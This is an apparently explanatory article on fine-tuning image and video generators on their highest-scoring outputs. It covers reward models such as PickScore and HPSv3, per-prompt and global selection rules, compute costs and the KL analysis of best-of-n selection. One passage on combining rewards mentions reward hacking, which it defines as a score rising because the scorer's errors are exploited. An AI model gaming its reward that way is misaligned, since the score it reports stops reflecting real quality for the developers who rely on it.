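# Fine-Tuning Image and Video Generators on Their Highest-Scoring Outputs

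## Image generators, reward models and fine-tuning

Filtered fine-tuning improves an image or video generator by training it on a selection of its own outputs. For a prompt such as "a green teapot to the left of two lemons", the generator produces perhaps sixteen images. A second network, called a reward model, gives each image a single numerical score, usually taking the prompt as input too. The developer keeps the highest-scoring image and does the same for thousands of other prompts, then trains the generator on the kept images with the same loss used in its original training.

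Papers also call this rejection sampling fine-tuning or reward-ranked fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) treat the variants as one procedure: generate samples, accept those with high rewards, and run standard training on them. The sixteen images are the candidates, the generator before this training is the base model, and the selection rule determines which candidates stay. No person needs to look at the images. If the reward model cannot distinguish left from right, images with the teapot on the wrong side of the lemons also go into the training set, so the result depends a good deal on the reward model's inputs and training data.

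### From noise to an image

Most current image and video generators are diffusion models or flow models, which are close relatives. Both learn to undo noise. In training, a program takes an image $x_0$ with its caption $c$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same size, and mixes the two into $x_t = a_t x_0 + b_t \epsilon$. The time $t$ sets the proportions, from almost all image at one end to almost all noise at the other. The network receives the mixture, the caption and $t$, and has to recover the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that guess, averaged over images, noise draws and times:

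$$L_{\text{diffusion}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, derive this loss by treating generation as a random process that runs backwards from noise to data. A flow model mixes along a straight line, $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and its network predicts the direction of that line instead of the noise:

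$$L_{\text{flow}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert (\epsilon-x_0)-v_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2$$

To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise, runs the network, moves a small step towards the predicted clean image, and repeats. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, used 40 such steps for each 512-by-512 image from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open flow model from the company Stability AI. A different draw of starting noise gives a different image, which is where the sixteen candidates come from. (Most of these models work on a latent, a smaller array of numbers into which an autoencoder compresses the picture. For video the latent spans many frames. The loss keeps its form.)

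Neither loss contains a term for quality, so a network that minimises either one reproduces good and bad images in the same proportions as its training set. Filtered fine-tuning changes those proportions in the training data and keeps the same loss.

Autoregressive image models instead turn a picture into a sequence of tokens and predict each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, much as a language model does with words. Multiplying the tokens' predicted probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. Anil and colleagues point out that this probability is intractable for diffusion models.

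### Learning a score from choices between two images

People find it easier to say which of two pictures they like better than to put a number on either. Most reward models therefore learn from pairs: two images for the same prompt $c$, of which somebody preferred $x_w$ to $x_l$. The usual link between such choices and a score $r$ is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write as

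$$P(x_w \succ x_l \mid c)=\sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two images with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An image that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of $-\log P$ over all pairs.

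The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every image for the teapot prompt would not change any probability, so pairwise choices determine how the sixteen teapots compare with one another but do not directly determine how a teapot compares with a portrait. A selection rule that applies one threshold to all prompts relies on comparisons between prompts, which the training data does not include.

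The choices are noisy. The annotators hired for *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) agreed with each other on 65.3% of pairs, and the finished model predicted their choices about equally well, at 65.1%. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tries to allow for this noise. Its network outputs a mean and a spread for each image's score, and the predicted probability averages the formula above over both images' spreads.

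### The main kinds of scorer

CLIPScore, the oldest scorer still in wide use, is not based on preferences. It uses CLIP, a pair of encoders that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One encoder turns an image into a vector and the other does the same for text. CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and it measures how well the image and text match. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, describe its best-known weakness, which is that the text encoder can act as a "bag of words" and give similar vectors to a horse eating grass and grass eating a horse.

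The LAION aesthetic predictor scores an image without using the prompt. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as a linear model on top of CLIP's image vector, fitted to ratings from 1 to 10 of 176,000 synthetic images, 15,000 logos and 250,000 photographs from a photography contest site. More complex networks predicted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann's team chose the linear one because its rankings looked best to them. The first Stable Diffusion was trained on the roughly 600 million pictures that scored 5 or more. 6.5 is still a common cut-off for "high quality", according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026).

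Preference models take the image and the prompt and learn from pairwise choices. They differ mainly in who made the choices. For ImageReward, people recruited by a data annotation company ranked four to nine images per prompt. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) built PickScore from the clicks of 4,375 people who had written the prompts themselves in a free web app. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used the choices of 57 contractors with no training in art. HPSv2.1, which many later experiments use, is an updated release of that scorer. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS). Crowd workers judged each pair separately on aesthetics, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality, and the model can output a score for each.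 For HPSv3, annotators first had to match the choices of professional artists on 16 of 20 test pairs. Its data also includes real photographs, to set an upper bound on quality. Ma and colleagues kept only the top tenth of these photographs in each category, as ranked by an aesthetic predictor, which is an older kind of scorer.

Question-answering scorers return to measuring whether the picture matches the text. *TIFA* (2023) breaks a prompt into many questions, such as whether there is a teapot and what colour it is, and counts the correct answers. VQAScore, from Lin and colleagues, uses only one question. A vision-language model receives the image and the question "Does this figure show 'a green teapot to the left of two lemons'?", and the score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". Lin and colleagues trained their own version, CLIP-FlanT5, on 665,000 public examples of questions about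 images, with no human preferences.

*DiT-Reward* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested most of these scorers on the same sets of human choices. The last column below gives the results on pairs from HPDv3, HPSv3's own dataset, where guessing would score 50%.

| Scorer | Takes in | Built on | Learned from | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | image, prompt | CLIP | images with captions | 48.6% |
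| LAION aesthetic predictor | image | CLIP | ratings from 1 to 10 | 59.9% |
| ImageReward | image, prompt | BLIP, an image-text model | 136,892 comparisons | 58.6% |
| PickScore | image, prompt | CLIP | 583,747 choices | 65.6% |
| HPSv2 | image, prompt | CLIP | 798,090 choices, including test data | 65.3% |
| MPS | image, prompt, quality dimension | CLIP | 918,315 pairs, including test data | 64.3% |
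| HPSv3 | image, prompt | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons | 76.9% |
| VQAScore | image, prompt as a question | a vision-language model | questions and answers about images | not tested |

Part of HPSv3's lead comes from being tested on its own data. On pairs from the Pick-a-Pic web app, the order reverses, with PickScore matching human preferences 70.5% of the time and HPSv3 65.1%. Agreement with preferences also doesn't show how well a scorer recognizes what is in a picture. Su and colleagues gave several scorers one image and two descriptions that differed only in where things were. CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 picked the right description between 48.9% and 52.0% of the time, which is about chance, while HPSv3 picked it 85.9% of the time. Filtering with any of the first four would therefore do little to select images with objects in the right places.

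All these families remain in use in 2026. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, list PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore, CLIP and the aesthetic predictor among the widely used scorers, and find demographic biases in them. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) also audits four of the older scorers. Newer experiments tend to use scorers built on large vision-language models. Yang and colleagues took HPSv3 as the standard to beat, and it already has a successor, *HPSv3++* (2026). Bhatnagar's main scorer uses the VQAScore question with InternVL3.5-8B, a recent open model, and PickScore and CLIPScore are weaker alternatives. Developers also combine scorers. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a first round of training on preference, faithfulness and constraint rewards,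 and a second that adds rewards to counter the reward hacking seen in the first. Reward hacking is a rise in score that comes from exploiting the scorer's errors rather than from better images.

### Changing all the weights or adding a few

There are two common ways to train the generator on the kept images. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the generator. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it trains two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, and the network uses $W + BA$ (up to a scaling factor) in place of $W$. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and the rank $r$ is 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers for this matrix instead of 16.8 million.

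The saving matters most for large generators. The developers who combined rewards used LoRA for both of their base models, FLUX.2 dev with 32 billion parameters and Ideogram 4 with 9.3 billion. LoRA also adds no computation after training if the developer adds $BA$ to $W$ and discards the separate matrices, as Bhatnagar did. However, the low rank limits how far the weights can move. When Su and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on preferences, LoRA preserved slightly more of the model's earlier abilities than full fine-tuning but fitted the new data slightly less well.

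### Other uses of the same score

In filtered fine-tuning the score does one job, which is to decide what enters the training set. It can come from a neural network, an object detector or a person with a clipboard, since the training never needs its gradient. The main alternatives use scores, or the human choices behind them, differently:

- Best-of-n at generation time leaves the generator as it is, draws n candidates for every request and returns the one with the highest score, so each image costs about n times as much.
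- Reward-weighted fine-tuning trains on all the candidates and multiplies each one's loss by a weight that grows with its score.
- Policy-gradient reinforcement learning, as in DDPO and Flow-GRPO, treats each denoising step as an action and raises the probability of steps that led to high scores.
- Preference optimisation, as in Diffusion-DPO, trains on pairs of outputs so that the preferred one becomes more likely than the rejected one.
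- Back-propagating the reward follows the reward model's gradient back through the sampling steps into the generator's weights, through all of them or only the last few in the method of Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*.

Uehara and colleagues make the standard argument against relying on selection, which is that it works well only when the base model already has a fair chance of producing a high-scoring image. They are discussing selection without any training, but a single round of filtered fine-tuning has the same problem because it can train only on images the base model produced. If the base model draws the teapot correctly once in a hundred tries, a set of sixteen candidates will include a correct one about 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, even a perfect reward model has no correct image to select.

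### GenEval and FID

Many experiments report their gains on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts much like the teapot one. An object detector called Mask2Former finds the objects in each image, fixed rules check them and their counts, colours and positions against the prompt, and the score is the share of images that pass. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scores 0.63. Because the check is automatic, developers also train on it. Flow-GRPO used GenEval as its reward and raised the same model's score to 0.95. Such a score needs careful interpretation because it is a training reward (the score used to guide training) rather than a held-out reward (a different score kept for testing). Bhatnagar also notes that GenEval has drifted away from human judgement as generators have improved. Its successor, GenEval 2, replaces the detector with small questions to a vision-language model, and *Distill the Correction,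 Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports results on both benchmarks.

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares whole sets of images. It passes a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones through an image classifier called Inception, takes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features in each set, and computes

$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

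where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. FID takes no account of the prompts, and it cannot rank the sixteen teapots because it has no value for a single image. It also tracks human taste badly. When Kirstain and colleagues had people compare nine generators, the ranking by FID correlated with theirs at −0.900, against 0.917 for PickScore. Xu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.09 across six generators. Both teams were presenting a rival metric, though FID was never designed to measure preference in the first place. What it can register, and no average of single-image scores can, is a loss of variety: a generator that draws the same handsome teapot every time may please a reward model, but the covariance of its images shrinks and its FID gets worse.

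## How a filtered training set is built, step by step

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes filtered fine-tuning as a loop in which each tuned generator supplies the candidates for the next round, and applies it to both language models and image generators. Most of the decisions and most of the computing come before any training.

### Choosing the prompts

The prompts largely determine which kinds of picture improve. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on language models, Lambert (2026) says the simplest option is to reuse the prompts from an earlier round of fine-tuning, but warns that this can cause some overfitting. With images, developers either sample prompts from a public collection or have a language model write new ones. For *DreamSync*, Sun, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 write 28,250 prompts, giving it five handwritten examples,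 a prompt length and one of twelve categories, such as counting or food. PaLM 2 also wrote about ten questions per prompt for the scorer to use later, then removed those without a single clear answer.

Difficulty matters as well as subject. Suppose the base model draws a prompt correctly with probability $p$, and the filter keeps exactly the correct images. At $p=0$ there is nothing to train on. At $p=1$ the filter removes nothing, so the training set is a random sample of what the generator already produces, and training on it has no reason to move the weights one way or another. The useful prompts lie in between, and a little algebra shows where. Let $g_{\text{right}}$ be the average change to the weights from training on a correct image, and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ the average change from an incorrect one. Over all of the generator's own samples the two cancel, $p\,g_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,g_{\text{wrong}}=0$,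 so training on only the correct images gives an average change per candidate of

$$p\,g_{\text{right}}=p(1-p)\,(g_{\text{right}}-g_{\text{wrong}})$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the generator succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and 0.01 at ninety-nine in a hundred. (The cancellation is only approximate in practice. Samplers usually exaggerate the influence of the prompt, a setting called guidance, so even unselected samples differ a bit from what the training loss alone would reproduce.)

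Many developers keep only one image per prompt, which changes how difficult a prompt should be to contribute most. A prompt with success rate $p$ then contributes if at least one of its $M$ candidates is correct, which has probability $1-(1-p)^M$, and its contribution is proportional to $1-p$. With eight candidates, the product of the two peaks at 0.68 when the success rate is about 24%, and drops to 0.15 at 2% and 0.05 at 95%. Generating more candidates makes harder prompts worth including.

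Chen, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues (2026) followed this principle in *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training*. They chose prompts from categories in which BAGEL, the open model they were tuning, succeeds only some of the time. When they tried GenEval-style prompts instead, BAGEL succeeded on all of the roughly 100 samples for 20.4% of the prompts, so it could learn little from those.

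### Generating candidates, and whose

*DreamSync* used eight candidates for each prompt, based on an earlier estimate that five to ten samples usually include a good image. Lambert reports that successful language-model projects have used 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt, and that using too few makes training noisy or biased.

The candidates also have to differ from one another, since scoring eight near-copies gives no useful basis for selection. Starting each candidate from different noise provides some variety. *CRAFT* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) added more by using a language model to rewrite each prompt several times and generating from the rewrites as well as the original.

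In the basic method, the candidates come from the same generator that the developer will train, though the procedure doesn't require this. Lambert notes that some projects mix in outputs from several models, and that nobody has established how best to do it. Training a generator on its own filtered outputs makes some of its existing behaviour more frequent. If the outputs come from a stronger generator, the process is distillation. The weaker generator learns to copy the stronger one and can pick up things it almost never produced before, but it can also pick up the stronger generator's faults.

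Distillation makes a gain hard to interpret, because even unfiltered images from a stronger model may improve a weaker one. Lambert's companion code includes a check that works with or without distillation. It pairs each run on selected outputs with a control run on the same number of outputs picked at random from the same pool. If the selected run does no better than the control, selecting by score didn't help. Experiments that compare the tuned generator only with the base model can't show whether the selection helped.

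### Selecting across prompts or within them

A global selection rule pools the candidates for all prompts and keeps either those scoring above a threshold or the top K. A per-prompt rule ranks each prompt's M candidates separately and keeps the top K for each prompt. The table below uses invented scores to compare these rules on an easy prompt, a middling one and a hard one, with four candidates each. Each of the last three columns lists the scores of the images that one rule keeps.

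| Prompt | Scores | Top three overall | Best for each prompt | Best for each prompt, if at least 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a red apple | 0.93, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88 | 0.93, 0.91, 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| a green teapot to the left of two lemons | 0.86, 0.52, 0.47, 0.31 | none | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| five owls reading four newspapers | 0.34, 0.29, 0.22, 0.15 | none | 0.34 | none |

The global ranking keeps three images of apples. Even the lowest-scoring apple image outscores the best teapot image, so a fourth pick would be another apple. The generator could already draw apples, so it learns almost nothing from these images.

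Ranking within each prompt covers all three prompts, but it keeps an owl picture with a score of 0.34, which probably has the wrong number of owls or newspapers. The training loss treats that picture as a correct match for its caption, just like the other two. The rule in the last column avoids this by requiring a minimum score first and then taking the best remaining image for each prompt. But this drops the hardest prompts, which may be the ones the developer cared about.

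Dong and colleagues rank images within each prompt, partly because a reward model's scores may not be comparable across prompts. They use only the order of the scores, so stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change which images they keep. They suspect this also makes the method more robust to errors in the reward.

An absolute threshold makes more sense when the scorer outputs something like a probability that the output matches its prompt. Chen and colleagues used a VQAScore-style scorer built on Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, and a cut-off of 0.5 kept 57.1% of their 357,300 samples. Passing the cut-off is still weak evidence that an image is correct. On another large set of BAGEL images, which GenEval's object detector had labelled as correct or incorrect, the same cut-off let through more than half of the incorrect ones.

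How strict to be is a separate decision. Anil and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 1,600 benchmark prompts with several values of K and M. These are the average VQAScores on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Images kept for each prompt | Share kept | Images generated | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | – | – | 66.3 |
| best 1 of 4 | 25% | 6,400 | 69.4 |
| best 25 of 100 | 25% | 160,000 | 70.0 |
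| best 1 of 100 | 1% | 160,000 | 71.2 |

The two runs that kept a quarter of their candidates ended with similar scores, although one had 25 times as many training images. Keeping one in a hundred instead of one in four added 1.8 points but required 25 times as much sampling, which seems worthwhile only if sampling takes little compute. VQAScore was also the training reward, and the test prompts were the training prompts, so the scores are a better measure of how strongly the selection affected the model than of how good the pictures are.

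### Several scorers, and near-duplicates

Developers combine scorers in two main ways. One is a weighted sum, which lets a high score make up for a low one, so an attractive image of a teapot may still pass with one lemon missing. The other is to require a pass on every score. *DreamSync* kept an image only if at least 90% of the questions about it were answered correctly and it scored at least 0.6 on VILA, a model that rates visual appeal. CRAFT's strictest rule works similarly with three scorers.

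Requiring candidates to pass every test shrinks the training set quickly. If 30% of candidates pass one test and 40% pass another, and the results are independent, only 12% pass both. A second scorer adds less protection if it misses the same flaws as the first, as may well happen when both are derived from CLIP.

When several images for a prompt pass both tests, *DreamSync* keeps only the one with the highest visual appeal. Otherwise an easy prompt could add eight images to the training set while a hard prompt added only one, which would bias the set toward easy prompts, as the global ranking does.

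A developer who keeps more than one image per prompt has to watch for near-duplicates. If seven of eight passing images show the same teapot on the same table, the generator trains on that composition seven times. Anil and colleagues handle this by keeping exactly one of an output's $N$ copies, each with a $1/N$ chance of being chosen, so rare successes count as much as common ones. They applied the rule to generated molecules, where a chemistry program can tell whether two are identical. Images have no such clean test, so a developer has to choose a similarity measure and a cutoff for what counts as a duplicate.

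### Captions and the training loss

Each kept image needs a caption, which is normally the prompt that produced it. Any mistake by the scorer becomes a false label at this step.

Sun and colleagues generate some images from the rewritten prompts but use the original prompts for all scoring and training. The tuned generator can then produce from a short request what it could previously produce only from an elaborate one. Scoring has to use the original prompt because an image can match an elaborate rewrite but miss what the user asked for.

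The training itself is ordinary. Anil and colleagues trained a LoRA for ten passes through the kept images, and for a first version of the method they could use standard training scripts unchanged. Filtering is in fact a special case of a more general loss, which gives each image $x_i$ with caption $c_i$ a weight $w_i$:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\ell_\theta(x_i,c_i),\qquad w_i=e^{\beta z_i},\qquad z_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

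Here $\ell_\theta$ is the usual denoising error, $r_i$ is the image's score, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights rise with the score. This is reward-weighted fine-tuning. Replace the exponential with a weight of 1 for each of the $n$ images that the selection rule keeps and 0 for the rest, and the loss becomes

$$L(\theta)=\frac{n}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{kept}}\ell_\theta(x_i,c_i)$$

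which is the ordinary loss on the kept images, times a constant that only affects the step size.

At $\beta=0$ every image has a weight of 1, so the scores have no effect. Chen and colleagues used $\beta=5$, which gives an image one standard deviation above average a weight of 148 and an image one standard deviation below average a weight of 0.007. Weighting this steep works much like a filter, though it still distinguishes good images from very good ones. Chen and colleagues tried both methods and got better results from the weights than from the cut-off at 0.5.

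The mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ can be computed globally or per prompt. Chen and colleagues compute them over all samples. With $\beta=5$, this gives the four apples among the twelve invented scores above 90% of the total weight, the best teapot 10% and the owls practically none. CRAFT computes them separately for each prompt, which spreads the weight more evenly because the best apple, teapot and owl pictures are then 1.4, 1.6 and 1.3 standard deviations above their own averages. But this also inflates trivial differences. The apples' scores span only 0.05, yet dividing by their tiny standard deviation puts the best and worst apples almost as far apart as the best and worst teapots.

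### Another round

After training, the developer can stop or generate new candidates from the tuned generator. Dong and colleagues repeat the loop until the reward stops rising. *DreamSync* ran three rounds, after which the returns diminished. Another round may produce passing images for prompts that had none, and in *DreamSync* the share of prompts that yielded a training image rose from round to round. But the tuned generator has already trained on the scorer's mistakes, and the same scorer is unlikely to catch those mistakes in the new candidates.

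### Where the computing goes

If a model generates eight images for each of 10,000 prompts, and a quarter of the prompts have at least one image that passes, then keeping one image for each of those prompts leaves 2,500 training images out of 80,000, or one in 32. That pass rate is close to the first round of *DreamSync*, where slightly more than 25% of prompts survived filtering.

Papers do not always make clear whether they report the share of prompts or the share of candidates that survive filtering, and the two can differ widely. If each prompt has eight candidates with the same independent chance of passing, and a prompt survives when at least one passes, then a 25% survival rate for prompts means that only about 3.5% of candidates pass. If 25% of candidates pass, about 90% of prompts survive.

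Using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on an A100, a data-centre GPU, Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds to generate one image and 0.04 seconds to score it. The estimate below uses those times, the same 40 sampling steps per image, and ten passes through the training set. Each training step on an image uses one random noise level, so it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, which together take roughly as much compute as three forward passes.

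| Stage | Work | Forward passes of the generator | A100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | 80,000 images, 40 steps each | 3,200,000 | 38.9 |
| Scoring | 80,000 images | 0 | 0.9 |
| Training | 2,500 images, ten times, at three passes each | 75,000 | 0.9 |

Generating the candidates takes about 96% of the time. A generator that needs only four steps would cut that stage to about four hours, and a slow scorer would increase the second row's share, but with a standard diffusion model, generation will usually take the most time. Figures for training alone can therefore be misleadingly low. Sun and colleagues report roughly four GPU-hours for fine-tuning SDXL, an open Stability AI model, but that figure excludes generating images for 10,000 prompts and their rewrites.

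Generating the candidates takes the most compute, but any number of GPUs can share the work because the candidates do not depend on one another. Dong and colleagues note that generating, scoring and training can run one after the other with a single model in memory, whereas PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method for language models when they wrote, typically needs four in memory at once. A developer can also save the scored candidates and reuse them. In the example, trying a stricter threshold or a different K takes another hour of training but no new images. A second round does need new images, because its candidates have to come from the new generator.

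### What the method does without

Filtered fine-tuning needs neither the reward model's gradient nor the probabilities of individual denoising steps. Policy-gradient methods need those probabilities and have to work through the whole path from noise to image. When Anil and colleagues ran DDPO, a policy-gradient method, for comparison, each training iteration took 50 gradient computations, one for each sampling step. A filtered training set contains only finished images and their captions, so the developer can discard the sampler's intermediate outputs.

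The rejected images can also be discarded, whereas preference optimisation needs a rejected image to compare with each preferred one. In the example, that means discarding 77,500 of the 80,000 images the developer paid for. Some of them would have been informative. An image of a teapot with three lemons shows the error that the generator tends to make, but the ordinary loss cannot use it.

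## Mathematical analysis: what selection does to the model's outputs

Discarding images changes the proportions among those that remain, and Bayes' rule gives the new proportions. Write $P_{\text{base}}(x\mid c)$ for the probability that the base model's sampler produces image $x$ for prompt $c$ (strictly a density, which changes nothing below). Write $a(x,c)$ for the acceptance probability, the chance that the selection rule keeps $x$ when it turns up among the candidates. The kept images then follow

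$$P_{\text{kept}}(x\mid c)=\frac{a(x,c)\,P_{\text{base}}(x\mid c)}{Z(c)},\qquad Z(c)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[a(x,c)]$$

where $Z(c)$ is the share of candidates that the rule keeps for that prompt. Training with the ordinary loss reproduces such proportions, so it moves the generator from $P_{\text{base}}$ towards $P_{\text{kept}}$. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, derive the same result for diffusion models, assuming infinitely many samples. Their version needs no cut-off. They turn each score into a number between 0 and 1 and accept the image with that probability.

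Images with equal acceptance probabilities keep their proportions relative to one another. If 70% of the base model's correct teapots stand on wooden tables, and the rule keeps every correct image and nothing else, then 70% of the kept teapots stand on wooden tables too. It is different if the table affects the score. For any feature $f$ of an image, the average changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[f]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{base}}(f,a)}{Z}$$

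Suppose half of the teapots stand on wood, and the rule keeps 30% of those and 20% of the others. Teapots on wood then make up 60% of the training set, although nobody asked for wood. Setting $f=a$ shows that the average acceptance probability rises by $\operatorname{Var}(a)/Z$, which is never negative, so one ideal round cannot lower it.

Inside the sampler, the change is a shift of direction at each denoising step. For a half-denoised image $x_t$, let $h$ be the chance that the base model would finish it as an image the rule accepts. The base model's direction is an average of the directions that lead to accepted and to rejected images, $v_{\text{base}}=h\,v_{\text{kept}}+(1-h)\,v_{\text{rejected}}$, and therefore

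$$h\,(v_{\text{kept}}-v_{\text{base}})=(1-h)\,(v_{\text{base}}-v_{\text{rejected}})$$

Moving towards the accepted images is the same as moving away from the rejected ones, so with unlimited data the rejected images would add nothing. Zheng and colleagues prove this, but they train on both sets because training on the accepted images alone led to collapse in their experiments. In those experiments they alternated sampling and training many times, whereas the formula describes one round and a perfect fit.

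"Perfect fit" in the formula means matching the distribution that the kept images came from. A network that fully minimised the loss on 2,500 kept images would just reproduce them. A real network, trained for a few passes or through a small LoRA, only approximates the distribution.

### The reward that a filter maximises without computing it

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a stated objective: raise the average reward without moving far from the base model. The distance is the KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\log Q(x)/P(x)]$, and the objective for a new distribution $Q$ is

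$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q[r(x)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\text{base}})$$

A larger $\alpha$ keeps the new model closer to the old one. The best $Q$ multiplies each image's base probability by an exponential of its reward,

$$Q^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z_r}\,P_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}$$

where $Z_r$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) includes a short proof. Substituting $Q^*$ into the objective turns it into $J(Q)=\alpha\log Z_r-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$. Only the last term depends on $Q$, and it vanishes exactly when $Q=Q^*$.

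Rejection sampling, which Lambert traces to computational statistics, can draw from $Q^*$ without any training. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, the sampler accepts each candidate with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\alpha}$, and the accepted candidates follow $Q^*$ exactly. But this method wastes many candidates. With scores from 0 to 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, an image that scores 0.5 has a 0.7% chance of acceptance. Developers therefore prefer rules that keep a fixed share of the candidates, such as the best of each batch.

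Anil and colleagues show that those rules solve the same kind of problem with a different reward. They call their general method GRAFT, for Generalized Rejection sAmpling Fine-Tuning. The central lemma comes from setting the formula for kept images equal to the formula for $Q^*$. The two match when

$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha}=\log a(x)$$

So the kept images are the exact solution to a KL-regularised problem in which a reshaped reward $\hat r$ replaces the original score. (If the rule compares an image with other candidates, $a(x)$ is its average chance of acceptance over all the batches it could appear in.)

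The lemma alone restricts little, because any distribution over outputs the base model can produce solves some problem of this form if the reward is chosen afterwards. The result is useful because $\hat r$ never falls as the original score rises, and because the selection rule fixes the shape of $\hat r$. A threshold sets $\hat r$ to 0 above the cut-off and to minus infinity below it, so an image far above the cut-off gets no more reward than one that barely passes.

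Keeping the best of $M$ gives a smoother curve. Let $F$ be an image's score percentile, the share of the base model's images for the same prompt that score lower. The image wins if each of the other $M-1$ candidates scores lower, so

$$a(x)=F^{M-1},\qquad \frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha}=(M-1)\log F$$

With four candidates, an image at the 90th percentile has a chance of $0.9^3=0.73$ of being the one the rule keeps. For an image at the median the chance is $0.5^3=0.125$. Since the rule keeps one candidate in four, dividing by 0.25 shows how much more or less common each becomes:

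| Score percentile among the base model's images | Chance of being the best of 4 | Frequency after selection, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 50th | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 63rd | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 90th | 0.73 | 2.9 |
| 99th | 0.97 | 3.9 |

Selection mainly removes poor images. The factor by which it multiplies an image's frequency is only a third larger at the 99th percentile than at the 90th, and it never exceeds four.

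The text of the GRAFT paper gives the exponent in this case as $M$, which is a slip. The paper's general formula for keeping the top $K$ of $M$ is

$$\frac{\hat r(x)}{\alpha}=\log\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\binom{M-1}{k}F^{M-1-k}(1-F)^k$$

and with $K=1$ it reduces to $(M-1)\log F$. The paper's own example with two candidates agrees, since its reshaped reward is $\log F$ and not $2\log F$. An exponent of $M$ would mean that an image had to beat itself as well as its rivals. For four candidates, it would put the 90th percentile 10.5 times ahead of the median, when the true ratio is 5.8.

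### How far selection moves the model

The KL cost of keeping the best of $n$ follows from the same percentiles. Selection multiplies an image's probability by $nF^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the kept images. Among those images $\log F$ averages $-1/n$, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[\log F]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

A threshold that keeps a share $s$ of the images multiplies the probability of each image it keeps by $1/s$, so the KL divergence from the original distribution is $\log(1/s)$. Keeping the top tenth gives a divergence of 2.30 nats, compared with 1.40 for choosing the best of 10 images and 0.64 for the best of 4.

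Keeping the best image from each batch of 10 and keeping only images in the base model's top tenth both retain one image in ten, but the top-tenth threshold moves the model much further. The best image in a weak batch may be mediocre, but it is still kept. About 35% of the images that win a batch of ten fall below the base model's top tenth, and a threshold would discard all of them. For the same reason, larger batches move the model further even when the fraction kept is the same. Keeping the best 25 of 100 works almost like a threshold and moves the model about 1.2 nats, nearly twice as far as keeping the best 1 of 4.

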